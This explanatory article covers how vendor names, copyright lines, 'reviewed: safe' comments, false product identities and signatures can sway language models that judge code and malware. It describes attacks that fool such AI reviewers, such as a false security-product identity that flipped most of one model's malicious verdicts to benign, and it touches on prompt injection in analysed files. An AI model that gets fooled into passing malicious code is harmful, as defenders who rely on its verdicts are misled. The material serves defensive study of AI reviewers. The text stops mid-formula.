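# How vendor names and labels mislead language models that judge software security

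## How language models are used to judge whether software is safe

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in and produce text, including program code. Software companies now use them to check code for security. A developer or an automated system gives the model a file, a proposed change or a compiled program, and the model returns a verdict, such as safe or vulnerable. Surface cues can change that verdict. These are features that anyone can alter without changing what the program does, such as a company's name in a copyright line, the author's reputation or a note that the file has passed a check.

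### Two questions about a program

A vulnerability is a flaw that nobody intended and that an attacker can use. This function in the language C, invented as an example, has one:

```c
struct user {
    char name[32];
    int  is_admin;
};

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *input, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, input, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
}
```

`set_name` copies a name received over a network into a 32-character space without checking its length. The space fits 31 characters plus the zero that marks the end of the text. A longer name overwrites the memory after it, which here holds the flag that decides whether the user is an administrator. This assumes that no other part of the program checks the length. If the calling code did, the missing check in `set_name` would be harmless. Adding `if (len >= sizeof u->name) return;` at the top of the function fixes the flaw.

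Malware does harm by design, so there is no missing line of code to find. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a Windows backdoor that appeared in May 2026. It gives a remote operator a command line, lists directories, uploads files, and disguises its traffic as that of Google and Microsoft services. Legitimate software can look similar. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025), in *Reversing at Scale*, describe a case at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Their model accurately described a component that kept a connection open and accepted commands, but classed it as malicious when it was a legitimate part of a programmer's tool.

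Checking the answer is also harder for malware. A tester can confirm the flaw in `set_name` by sending an overlong name and watching the program fail. There is no such test for malware. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, many behaviours do not clearly mark a file as malicious or benign, and the only final check is an expert's review.

### What the model receives

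A model given source code receives the same text a programmer would read, including much that doesn't affect how the program runs. Programmers choose names such as `is_admin` to help each other understand the code, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, discards comments. A vendor's name can appear in the copyright notice at the top of the file, in a comment, in the package name or in the prefix of a function name.

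Much reviewing is done on changes rather than whole programs. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, which contains the added and deleted lines (the diff), a title, a description and the author's account name. Review tools pass much of this to the model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description into the model's prompt next to the diff. CodeRabbit includes titles, descriptions and commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each saved change. A vendor's name can appear in any of these or in the author's e-mail address, and the person proposing the change writes nearly all of this text.

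Newer reviewers are agents, meaning they can open other files before they answer. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a snapshot of the whole repository, along with the diff and text from the commit message. With this access, the model can see a name anywhere in the project.

A binary, which is a compiled program file, contains machine instructions, some readable text and some descriptive fields. It has lost its comments and usually most of its internal names. A decompiler can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but for a large program the result is often too long for a model to process at once. Quintero and colleagues describe how VirusTotal avoids this problem for Apple programs by extracting a digest and sending it to Google's Gemini model in a single call. The digest contains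 the points where execution begins, the functions that the program imports from elsewhere or exports to other programs, the relevant strings (pieces of readable text) and summaries of selected functions.

A vendor's name can appear in a binary's metadata (the company, product and version fields), strings, file paths and exported function names. It can also appear in a digital signature, though a computer can check the signature.

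Some systems withhold the metadata from the model. VirusTotal did this when it ran its analyser on 9,981 new Apple binaries in one day. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the company's malware agent also gets each file without metadata or earlier labels. The model can still see names inside the file. The backdoor that Microsoft examined exports functions with names such as `BankofChina`, most of which only show a message box or quit. It also contains, in plain text, the name of Mustang Panda, the hacking group that the security firm Acronis had tied to this malware family with moderate confidence. Project Ire classed the file as malicious based on its behaviour and made no claim about who wrote it. Microsoft nevertheless warns that "suggestive strings can steer the verdict" and that one like the group's name could bias a model's analysis.

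### The tools in use in late 2026

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reported a new tier that has eight agents review one change and combines their findings. In July, GitHub (2026) added a command to its Copilot app that reviews unfinished changes before a developer opens a pull request and scores its findings for severity and confidence. Anthropic's *Code Review* also uses several agents, and it posts their findings as comments on the pull request. Anthropic's *Claude Security* reads a whole codebase and proposes patches for a person to review. Smith (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, reported that it now also runs inside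 the pull-request workflow.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. GitHub also has an automatic scanner for pull requests, AI Scan, whose findings are advisory and cannot block a change, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). The scan skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies through which outsiders usually contribute. A person still decides whether to accept the change, but perhaps in a hurry. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, cites a survey of 200 security and technology leaders in which 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. A hurried reviewer who sees no warning cannot tell from the scan alone whether the code is sound or the model missed a flaw.

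Malware triage assistants sort incoming files so that analysts can concentrate on the doubtful ones. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day and aims, in the long term, to have its assistant, Code Insight, reason about every one. Quintero and colleagues estimate that human analysts examined fewer than 1% of new files in that depth, even in large operations. Project Ire examines each file in more depth, using decompilers and other tools to analyse it function by function, and records the evidence for its verdict. Microsoft plans to deploy it inside its Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer.

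Autonomous vulnerability finders search existing software, whether or not anyone has proposed a change to it. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Over six months, Anthropic's own scans found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. To avoid this backlog, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* sends reports directly to open-source projects that enrol, without human review.

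### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a model reviews 200 code changes, half of them flawed, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless changes | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of flawed items that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 30 of 100, or 30%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 110, or about 73%. The same measures apply to malware, with "malicious" in place of "flawed". A model that flagged everything would have a recall and a false positive rate of 100%, so high recall alone is weak evidence that a model can tell flawed items from harmless ones.

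Precision depends on the share of files that are malicious as well as on the model. In August 2025 Microsoft reported two tests of Project Ire. On a set of Windows drivers, it had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and it flagged 2% of the harmless files. On nearly 4,000 hard files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, it had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.26 and a false positive rate of 4%. These last three figures imply that somewhat more than half of the hard files were malicious. If only one in a hundred had been malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 6%. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend arithmetically on that share, so they are better measures of a cue's effect.

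All three measures score only the verdict, which can be right for the wrong reason. A model might call `set_name` vulnerable because the function never checks whether `u` points to anything, when the actual flaw is the missing length check. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues collected 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and credited an agent only if it explained the root cause. Across eight models, recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. Scoring only a safe-or-vulnerable label would have counted those misses as successes.

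They also paired each flawed change with a repaired version. Agents often kept reporting problems in the same files after the repair. Scoring by location would therefore have credited about three in four scans of repaired code with finding a flaw that was no longer there. Experiments on surface cues mostly record the label the model gives, and a cue may change that label without changing the model's understanding of the code.

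### The paired experiment

Comparing a famous company's real code with a hobbyist's would not isolate the effect of the name, because the code differs too. The remedy is to hold the code fixed and vary only the cue. `set_name` can serve as the fixed code, in three versions. The bare version is the function as it stands above. The copyright version has one extra line at the top (Microsoft had no part in writing the function):

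```c
/* Copyright (c) Microsoft Corporation. All rights reserved. */
```

The reviewed version has this line instead:

```c
/* reviewed: safe */
```

Both lines are comments, so all three versions compile to the same machine instructions, and the same overlong name breaks each of them. If a model flags the bare version and passes the copyright version, the flaw cannot explain the difference. One such pair is weak evidence because a model's output can vary between runs on identical input. An experiment therefore needs many functions, and it also needs a repaired copy of each. If the copyright line reduces flags on flawed and repaired functions equally, the model has become more reluctant to flag code but no worse at telling flawed functions from repaired ones.

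Shahriar and colleagues put the design into symbols. They write the verdict as f(C, S), where S is the code and C is the context around it; the value is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. S stays the same while C changes between a reassuring and an alarming form. The recall gap is then

recall gap = recall under the alarming cue − recall under the reassuring cue,

and the gap in false positive rate follows the same pattern on harmless code. If a model flags 70 of 100 flawed functions under the alarming cue and 50 under the reassuring one, the recall gap is 20 points. A neutral request, "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable", supplies a baseline, so that one can tell whether the reassuring cue lowered recall or the alarming cue raised it.

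The study tested eight models on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. The Python and Java sets contained only vulnerable code, 970 and 1,242 pieces, so those results measure recall but not false alarms. Each kind of cue had two wordings, in case an effect depended on a single phrase. To test whether differences could be due to chance, the study used McNemar's test, which considers only the items whose verdict changed between the two conditions and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. The recall gap can be near zero even when many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

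The researchers capped each explanation at ten words, which they acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning. They also put their cues in the request, in the sentences that introduce the code, whereas the two comments above `set_name` are inside the file. A model has more reason to believe the person asking than a comment in the file it is examining, so the effect may differ in size between the two placements.

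## What counts as a surface cue

The copyright line and the "reviewed: safe" comment above `set_name` are surface cues because deleting them leaves the function exactly as dangerous as before. More generally, a feature is a surface cue if changing it, while keeping the program's behaviour the same, does not change the correct verdict. If the model's verdict changes anyway, the cue has caused an error, since the same program cannot be both safe and vulnerable.

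The model's error may be on the version with the cue or the one without it. A model that flags the bare `set_name` but passes the version with the copyright notice has missed a real flaw because of the name. If it instead passes the bare version and flags one that a comment attributes to a beginner, the flag is correct, but the comment doesn't justify it. The same comment might well lead the model to flag the repaired function too.

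*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI tools for programming, uses "surface cues" to mean whatever vulnerability detectors rely on instead of the code's meaning. The test above is narrower because it considers only whether the answer changes, not how the model reached it.

### The test in symbols

Shahriar and colleagues write a verdict as f(C, S), with the cue in the context C and the whole file in S. Comments and vendor names often sit inside the file, so a general test needs a different dividing line. Let S stand for the instructions that determine what the program does, and C for everything else the model reads. A model is invariant to a cue if

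f(C, S) = f(C′, S)

for every program S and every pair of contexts C and C′ that differ only in that cue. Write y(S) for the correct verdict. C does not appear in it because, as Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, put it, a vulnerability "is present or absent regardless of how the change is described". If f(C, S) and f(C′, S) differ, exactly one of them equals y(S).

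*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies the same condition to text classifiers. It writes the condition as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the classifier, z is whatever should not affect the output, and X(z) is the input as it would have been with that value of z. For example, a program that judges whether a text is favourable should give the same answer when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

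The recall gap is a weaker test than invariance, because a model that changes its verdicts in ways that cancel out has no gap but is still not invariant. Invariance doesn't prove skill either, since a useless model that flags every function is invariant to every cue. Because answers vary between runs, the equation has to hold for the probability of a flag, not for a single answer.

Keeping a program's behaviour fixed is easy when the cue is a comment, but editing a binary can change how the program behaves. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built matched versions of each test program and automatically confirmed that the behaviour under study was the same in all of them.

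The wording of the request is harder to classify. Shahriar and colleagues also compared a request to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" with a request to identify potential violations, and they acknowledge that these are different tasks. A model that answers the two requests differently has not necessarily made an error. A sentence about the consequences of missing a flaw does not change the question, so it does count as a cue under the test, but the operator of the review tool normally writes that sentence, not the person submitting the code.

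### Four kinds of cue

The cues that arrive with the code fall into four kinds. They differ in subject, and in what a reviewer could check them against.

| Kind of cue | Example | Subject | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor or product name | "Microsoft Corporation" in a binary's company field | Who made the program | A valid signature from that company |
| Author reputation | "Written by our principal security engineer" | Who wrote the code and how good their past work was | Account records and the project's history |
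| Identifier or comment | A function named `sanitize`; "length checked above" | What the code does | The code itself |
| Label from an earlier check | "Passed the pre-merge security checks" | What another reviewer or tool concluded | That reviewer's or tool's own records |

A cue about the author's reputation need not relate to security. In one wording, Shahriar and colleagues attributed the code to either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, or a newly hired graduate. In another, they attributed it to either a long-time contributor known for making the software faster or a newcomer whose earlier work another project had rejected as inefficient. They also used a stronger and a weaker kind of label. In the stronger kind, an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. In the weaker, less direct kind, the code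 had or had not passed pre-merge checks.

A model can verify a bare label such as "SAFE" only by repeating the whole analysis, but a more specific report gives it particular claims to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists, for each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it and whatever the function fails to guarantee. They then gave models the same functions with true notes, false assurances that a missing check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. In `set_name`, such a note might concern the length passed to `memcpy`, and a model could check it by reading three lines.

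Even a true note is a surface cue by the invariance test, because deleting it would neither fix nor break the function. A note can still help a model find the right line, and if the model then judges the line itself, it will reach the same verdict whether the note is true or false. The model goes wrong when it accepts the note without checking the code.

### What a digital signature proves

A vendor's name in a text field is claimed provenance, which a digital signature can authenticate in a limited sense. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* describes the procedure. A certification authority, usually a company, checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that ties that identity to the publisher's public key. To sign a program, the publisher computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's contents, and encrypts it with the matching private key, which the publisher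 keeps secret. The recipient's computer computes the digest again, uses the public key to recover the signed one, and compares the two.

If they match, whoever holds the private key approved that content, and nobody has altered it since. The match doesn't show what the code does. Microsoft states that its signing system, Authenticode, "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". A publisher can sign a program even if `set_name` is missing its length check. The signature also leaves parts of the file uncovered so that publishers can add further signatures and timestamps later, and text in those parts is no more authoritative than a comment.

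Suppose a file has "Microsoft Corporation" in its company field and a valid signature. Whoever built the file typed the name in the field, whereas a certificate authority checked the name in the certificate. The two names can differ, since a small firm could use its own certificate to sign a file that has Microsoft's name in the company field. The company field is therefore still a surface cue, and the name in the certificate is the useful evidence. Unless a tool has verified the signature, "signed by Microsoft" in a summary given to a language model is only another claim.

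Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected about 3.2 million signed Windows files that were malicious or unwanted. About 1.29 million (40%) had invalid signatures. A common way to produce one is to copy a signature from legitimate software. The copy typically fails Windows' check and triggers a warning about an unknown developer, but a model that saw only the copied certificate's text would not have that warning.

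A stolen key defeats the signature check itself. Zhao and colleagues traced 21,991 files to 284 certificates whose private keys or signing machines attackers had compromised. Windows treats these files like benign ones from the same publisher. The true number may be much higher, since the researchers could not establish the type of abuse for another 1.89 million files with certificates from recognised authorities. In the best-known case, Stuxnet used a driver signed with a compromised certificate from the chip maker Realtek, according to MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020). Someone with Realtek's key had signed the driver without Realtek's approval. Removing the signature would not have made the driver harmless, so a model that called it safe because of the signature would have been wrong.

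Certification authorities can revoke a certificate once they learn of the abuse, but Zhao and colleagues found that they had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates in the collection. A trusted timestamp keeps a signature valid after the certificate expires, so expiry does not solve the problem. Attackers can also target the authority itself. SecurityWeek reported that in April 2026 intruders reached an internal support portal at DigiCert, a certification authority, and obtained code-signing certificates, which DigiCert later revoked.

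### Orders and unreadable code

A surface cue, such as a copyright line that makes code look more trustworthy, can influence a model's judgment without giving it instructions. Prompt injection is text, placed in the material a model is reading, that instructs the model to do something, such as report a file as harmless. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a text's instruction privilege, which is whether it is allowed to direct what the model does, from its evidential weight, which is what conclusions it can support. Text inside a file under examination should have no instruction privilege, though it may have some evidential weight. Prompt injection works when a model follows instructions in such text, while a surface cue works when a model gives the text more weight than it deserves.

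How a piece of text reached the model doesn't affect whether it is a surface cue. Even if a reliable tool extracts a string from a binary correctly, the binary's maker still chose the words. If three tools extract the same string, it is still only one piece of evidence.

A model that is good at ignoring orders can still be easy to mislead. In *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), embedded orders changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 correct "malicious" verdicts, while a false product identity with a matching explanation changed 30. A line such as "Reviewed by the security team, no further checks needed" combines a claim about an earlier check with something close to an order to stop checking.

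Obfuscation makes code hard to read without changing what it does. It passes the invariance test, since the correct verdict stays the same, but it is not a surface cue because it hides the flaw. A model that misses an obfuscated flaw may have failed to interpret the code rather than relied on something misleading. A surface cue is added beside a flaw that remains visible, and deleting the cue restores the original text, whereas undoing obfuscation requires transforming the code.

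Renaming an identifier adds a surface cue if the new name is false, such as `checked_len` for a variable that the code never checks. Changing `is_admin` to `a1` is a mild form of obfuscation instead, because it removes information that would have helped a reader.

### SolarWinds: a genuine name on malicious code

In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, a software company, installed backdoored updates to Orion, its network-monitoring product. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* concludes that the attackers probably added their code to one of Orion's library files before the final steps of the build. Those steps include signing, so SolarWinds itself signed the backdoored file. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that several of these updates, signed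 from March to May 2020, were posted on SolarWinds' own website. The *Malware Analysis Report* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, states that a legitimate SolarWinds installer put the altered file in place.

Here the company name was accurate, the signature was valid and the download came from the right website, but these cues could still mislead. The backdoor would have let an outsider start programs and delete files on the customer's machines even without the name and signature, so the correct verdict is "malicious" either way. A model that passed the file because of the name and signature would have made the same mistake as one that trusted a forged name.

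The attackers also wrote some of the file's cues themselves. They put the backdoor in a class called `OrionImprovementBusinessLayer`, a name that blends in with the surrounding code, and Microsoft notes that they avoided words such as "backdoor" and "keylogger". They also obfuscated readable strings by compressing and encoding them or replacing them with hashes. Pearce, in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, describes roughly 4,000 lines of "lightly obfuscated" code.

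A name is a surface cue only if nothing in the program's behaviour depends on it. One name in the case was therefore not a surface cue. The backdoor first checked that the program hosting it was `solarwinds.businesslayerhost.exe` and quit if it wasn't, so renaming the host would have changed what the backdoor did.

Huntress' *Supply Chain Exploitation of SolarWinds Orion Software* (2020) reports that one of 67 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the file early on 14 December 2020, the day after FireEye's announcement. By the time Huntress published, 44 of 70 flagged it. Huntress suggests that the signature helped the file get past such products, which were not language models. But antivirus engines often miss malware that nobody has reported yet, so the low early count alone is not enough to show that the signature helped.

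Similar attacks continue. MITRE lists a group, TeamPCP, that took over the release processes of legitimate projects, so that malicious packages received the projects' genuine signatures. Author identity has the same weakness. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reported that a hacker hijacked a developer's GitHub account and used it to replace release files of a tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with a program that steals secrets.

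### Where the definition strains

A programmer would expect a function named `sanitize` to remove dangerous characters from its input. This invented one returns the input untouched:

```c
char *sanitize(char *s) { return s; }
```

Suppose a vulnerable program calls a function named `sanitize`. Renaming the function `do_nothing` everywhere would not change the program's behaviour, so the name is a surface cue, and a model that judges the surrounding code safe because of the name has made an error. The error is plain if the model could see the function's body. If it saw only a diff that calls `sanitize`, with the body in another file, the name was the best evidence it had, and "safe" was a reasonable guess, though still wrong. An experiment that accepts only "safe" or "vulnerable" gives the model no way to answer that it needs to see the function. The test compares the verdict with the program,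 regardless of how much of it the model could see.

A product name and version number can be good evidence of a flaw and still be surface cues. Cisco's security research group, Talos, lists the compromised Orion versions as 2019.4 HF 5 through 2020.2.1. Anyone who finds one of those numbers on an Orion installation has good reason to suspect the backdoor. But the number is a surface cue because changing it would not remove the backdoor.

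A surface cue can help predict the correct judgement even when changing the cue would not change that judgement. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. The word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, even though swapping it for "sushi" would not make any review less favourable. The paper calls this "informativeness despite counterfactual invariance" and warns that such correlations are unlikely to be robust, because the pattern could reverse in another set of reviews. With software, there is the further problem that people who write malware can choose the names on it.

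The test counts every change of verdict as an error, including changes that would be right more often than not. Whether that is too strict depends on the task, and Veitch and colleagues call the question of which dependencies are spurious a "problem-specific judgement". The strict standard seems right for deciding whether a function has a flaw when its code is available. It fits less well when the task is to choose which of two million files an analyst should open first, or to look up a known component by name.

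The definition is hardest to apply to malware, because the correct verdict may not depend on the code alone. A program that lets someone control a computer remotely is a support tool when the owner's IT department installs it and malware when a thief does. The programmer's tool that VirusTotal's analyser misjudged was such a case. For malware, the correct verdict is better written y(S, O), where O is the program's actual origin and purpose. The test must hold both S and O fixed and change only the text. Typing "Microsoft" into the company field changes C but not O, so the name is still a surface cue even where the real maker matters. Vulnerabilities don't need O, because a missing length check is a flaw whoever wrote the code.

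## Vendor and product names in compiled programs

A vendor's name probably influences a language model's judgment more in a binary than in source code, because compilation removes most of what helps a reader understand a program but leaves the company and product fields in plain English.

### What compilation leaves readable

If a compiler translated `set_name` into machine instructions and a decompiler then turned it back into C, the result would look roughly like this:

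```c
void FUN_00101149(long param_1, void *param_2, ulong param_3)
{
    memcpy((void *)param_1, param_2, param_3);
    *(char *)(param_1 + param_3) = 0;
}
```

The compiled code still does the copying and still contains the name `memcpy`, which the program needs to find that function in a shared library. But the number 32, which gave the buffer's size in the source (`char name[32]`), is gone because the compiled function uses only the buffer's starting address. The compiled function also doesn't show that the administrator flag comes next in memory. To find the flaw, a reader would have to work out the layout from other functions that use the same memory.

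Real programs are even harder to analyze. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) explains that compilers also merge functions into the code that calls them, replace loops with repeated blocks and reorder instructions for speed.

A line such as "CompanyName: Microsoft Corporation" is still easy to read in a compiled program, and easy to change. Microsoft compared its sample of the LOTUSLITE backdoor with one that Acronis had described. The two had different file names, installation folders and labels for the entry that starts the program at logon, but they behaved in much the same way.

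Some triage systems show a model little besides readable text. In the main experiment in *MARS* (Choi, 2026), six models judged 1,195 Windows and Linux binaries from file headers, imported functions, strings and signature details, without decompiled code. Choi also trained a simple statistical classifier to name each malicious file's family from parts of this evidence, after deleting the family names. For this classifier and task, strings alone were nearly as useful as all the text. The classifier was right for 56.0% of Windows files using strings alone, 30.0% using imported function names alone and 59.7% using all the text. For Linux files, the figures were 80.7%, 48.0% and 82.1%.

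### How well models read the machine code

Grabowski and colleagues built a benchmark, BinaryAudit, to test whether models can find malicious code without the source code. They took open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses, and added backdoors that a skilled human analyst could spot fairly easily. They then gave AI agents the compiled files and free analysis tools such as the decompiler Ghidra. In most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor and got no credit for just guessing that a backdoor existed.

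The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of these tasks. On clean files, the models reported nonexistent problems, such as backdoors, 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that a server's setting for how long to keep cached data let an attacker run commands, but the source code only checks that the setting is a number.

In one case, a function name that survived compilation helped a model find a backdoor. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that a library in lighttpd imported a function for running shell commands, and traced the call to a function named `li_check_debug_header`. It described a "debug header" function that ran commands as "a classic backdoor pattern". It then decompiled the function and confirmed from the code that it executed commands sent by an outsider.

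In late November 2026, the top score on Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, was still 49%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, scored 46% with no false alarms. The leaderboard had no results for the leading models of late 2026, so the unchanged top score is weak evidence of current ability.

A newer benchmark, SRE-Bench, gives a better idea of that. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes 262 binaries built from 19 private programs, with six tasks for each binary. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the five models tested, completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the binaries. Malware was much harder, with the same model scoring 8% according to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026). *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), citing OpenAI, reports that the later GPT-6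 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the benchmark on its first attempt. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 55.9%, well above Zhang's, so the test conditions must have differed. Even by OpenAI's figures, the unsolved share fell from 44% to 12% between the two models.

A model that reads programs better should depend less on names, though nobody seems to have tested this. Better reading would help less in high-volume triage, because close reading is expensive. Choi estimates that a single direct verdict on extracted text costs $3 to $6 per thousand files. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) puts one full analysis by an agent at €5 to €20. At those rates, the two million files that VirusTotal receives each day would cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000 for quick verdicts and at least €10 million for full analyses. Most files will probably continue to get quick verdicts, for which the model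 sees mainly text.

### Recognising a product instead of reading it

A product name can also affect a verdict indirectly, by identifying the program. If the model has read that program's source code in training, it can rely on memory for what each part should do. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* uses programs written from scratch to prevent this. According to the paper, a test on a program that a model recognises measures memory rather than capability. Vals AI adds that small changes to a public program are not enough to hide its identity.

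BinaryAudit consists of public programs with small changes, and a product name may have contributed to one model's failure on it. BinaryAudit added seven lines to dnsmasq that ran any command arriving in a particular kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it started a command shell. But the model had identified the program as dnsmasq, which has a legitimate feature for running scripts when it assigns addresses, and it concluded that the function was probably part of that feature. It moved on without checking where the command came from.

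The model identified the program correctly, since the file was dnsmasq apart from the seven added lines, but it wrongly assumed that everything in the file belonged there. A model could make the same mistake with the backdoored SolarWinds update. It is less clear whether the word "dnsmasq" caused the error. The model might have recognised the program from its structure or its other strings, and Grabowski and colleagues did not report a run with the name removed. The model might also have made the same excuse for an unfamiliar server that ran scripts.

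### Three reports from malware analysts

Check Point Research's *GPT vs Malware Analysis* (2023) is an early account of a model judging binaries from text. In July and August 2023, its researchers gave GPT-4 highlights from two VirusTotal reports, one on the ransomware GandCrab and one on a file presented as Apple's push-notification program. In the second report, Apple's name appeared in the copyright line, the product and company fields, and the signature details. Two of 71 antivirus vendors had called that file malicious.

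GPT-4's stated reasons for its verdicts came from other parts of the reports. For GandCrab, it cited a command that deletes Windows' backup copies and the web addresses the program contacted. For the Apple file, its answers differed between runs. In one, it called the file "potentially malicious" and asked for further investigation. In another, it recommended phoning the two antivirus vendors to ask for their reasoning. In a run that ended in "benign", it cited matching hashes (fingerprints of a file's contents) and the lack of obvious malicious activity.

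In the published excerpts, GPT-4 never treats Apple's name as a reason to trust the file. It does use the name sensibly, by suggesting that Apple's support staff be asked to confirm the file's behaviour. But Choi notes from earlier research that a model's stated reasons can omit things that influenced its answer, and Check Point did not try the same report without Apple's name. The excerpts therefore can't show that the name had no effect on how much GPT-4 trusted the file. They also come from a model that is now more than three years old.

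G DATA, a German security company, tested newer models in early 2026. One sample, an Office document rather than a compiled program, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's equation editor. GPT-5.1-mini called it clean because it contained no macros, the small scripts that malicious documents often use. The model flagged one item as very suspicious, the domain `decalage.info`, which is the website of oletools, the software that had extracted the document's contents. Oletools prints this address at the top of its output. The larger GPT-5.1 later made the same mistake about the domain.

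That text came from the analyst's own tool, not the document's author, but the models treated it as part of the sample. A vendor's name could cause the same confusion if a tool printed its maker's name beside the fields it extracted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct verdict on the document unaided, so not every model made this error.

G DATA also found that models with access to VirusTotal results based their verdicts mostly on the scanner results. Telling the models to ignore those results helped only partly, because they still misjudged the importance of their other findings. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each took 30 minutes to write a working decryption script for a sample that had taken the analyst about six hours, but their skill with difficult code evidently did not make them good at weighing evidence. These findings come from one analyst's experience, with no count of how often each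 error occurred.

Microsoft warned that the hacker group's name in its backdoor could bias a verdict, but did not measure the effect. Its more detailed example is a function named `nf_unRegisterDriver`, which sounds as if it controls a driver that filters network traffic but actually creates the entry that starts the malware at logon. Project Ire noted the suspicious name but did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. Microsoft says a less careful agent would have reported that it did, sending defenders to look for behaviour that might not exist. This was a single run on a single file, and Microsoft did not compare it with a copy that lacked the misleading text.

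### Whether the name has an effect of its own

Choi and colleagues report the largest measured effect. A false security-product identity changed 30 of 35 malicious verdicts to benign on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same identity changed none to benign on Claude Opus 4.7, though Claude downgraded some. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the Gemini result, since a repeat of the test changed 29 verdicts to benign.

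The downgrades are harder to interpret because the study compared every other model's verdict with Gemini's original verdict, which was "malicious" for all 35 files. Claude gave a verdict other than "malicious" on 15 of them, but those 15 may include files it had already called "suspicious" before the change. This clearly happened with GPT-5.5 Pro, which gave such verdicts on 25 files and had already called nine of those "suspicious."

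The experiment also cannot show what the name contributed, because the researchers tested the false identity only together with a story that accounted for the program's behaviour. They write that the attack "does not rely on vendor identifiers alone". Another of their results suggests that the story mattered. Gemini gave a benign verdict on 16 of 40 Linux malware files, whose behaviour fitted the claimed identity less well. If only the name mattered, it should work about equally well whether or not it fitted the program. But the Linux files differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

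Choi's *MARS* study comes closer to a controlled test. It added benign-looking material to the evidence extracted from 91 malicious files and left everything else unchanged. Across three models asked for a direct verdict, recall fell by 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.1), a net loss of about a dozen alerts in some 270 verdicts. The added length probably wasn't the cause, since a large volume of unrelated material produced no clear change in recall. The models had been told that text from the file was untrusted, but the warning was about instructions in that text rather than false claims.

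This effect is much smaller than the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the material, files and models were all different. The result also does not isolate the effect of the vendor's name. Choi made this change only to malicious files, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

*MARS* also included a second design, in which a known publisher can lower the suspicion score by rule. The model lists claims about the file, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then adds them up:

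score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

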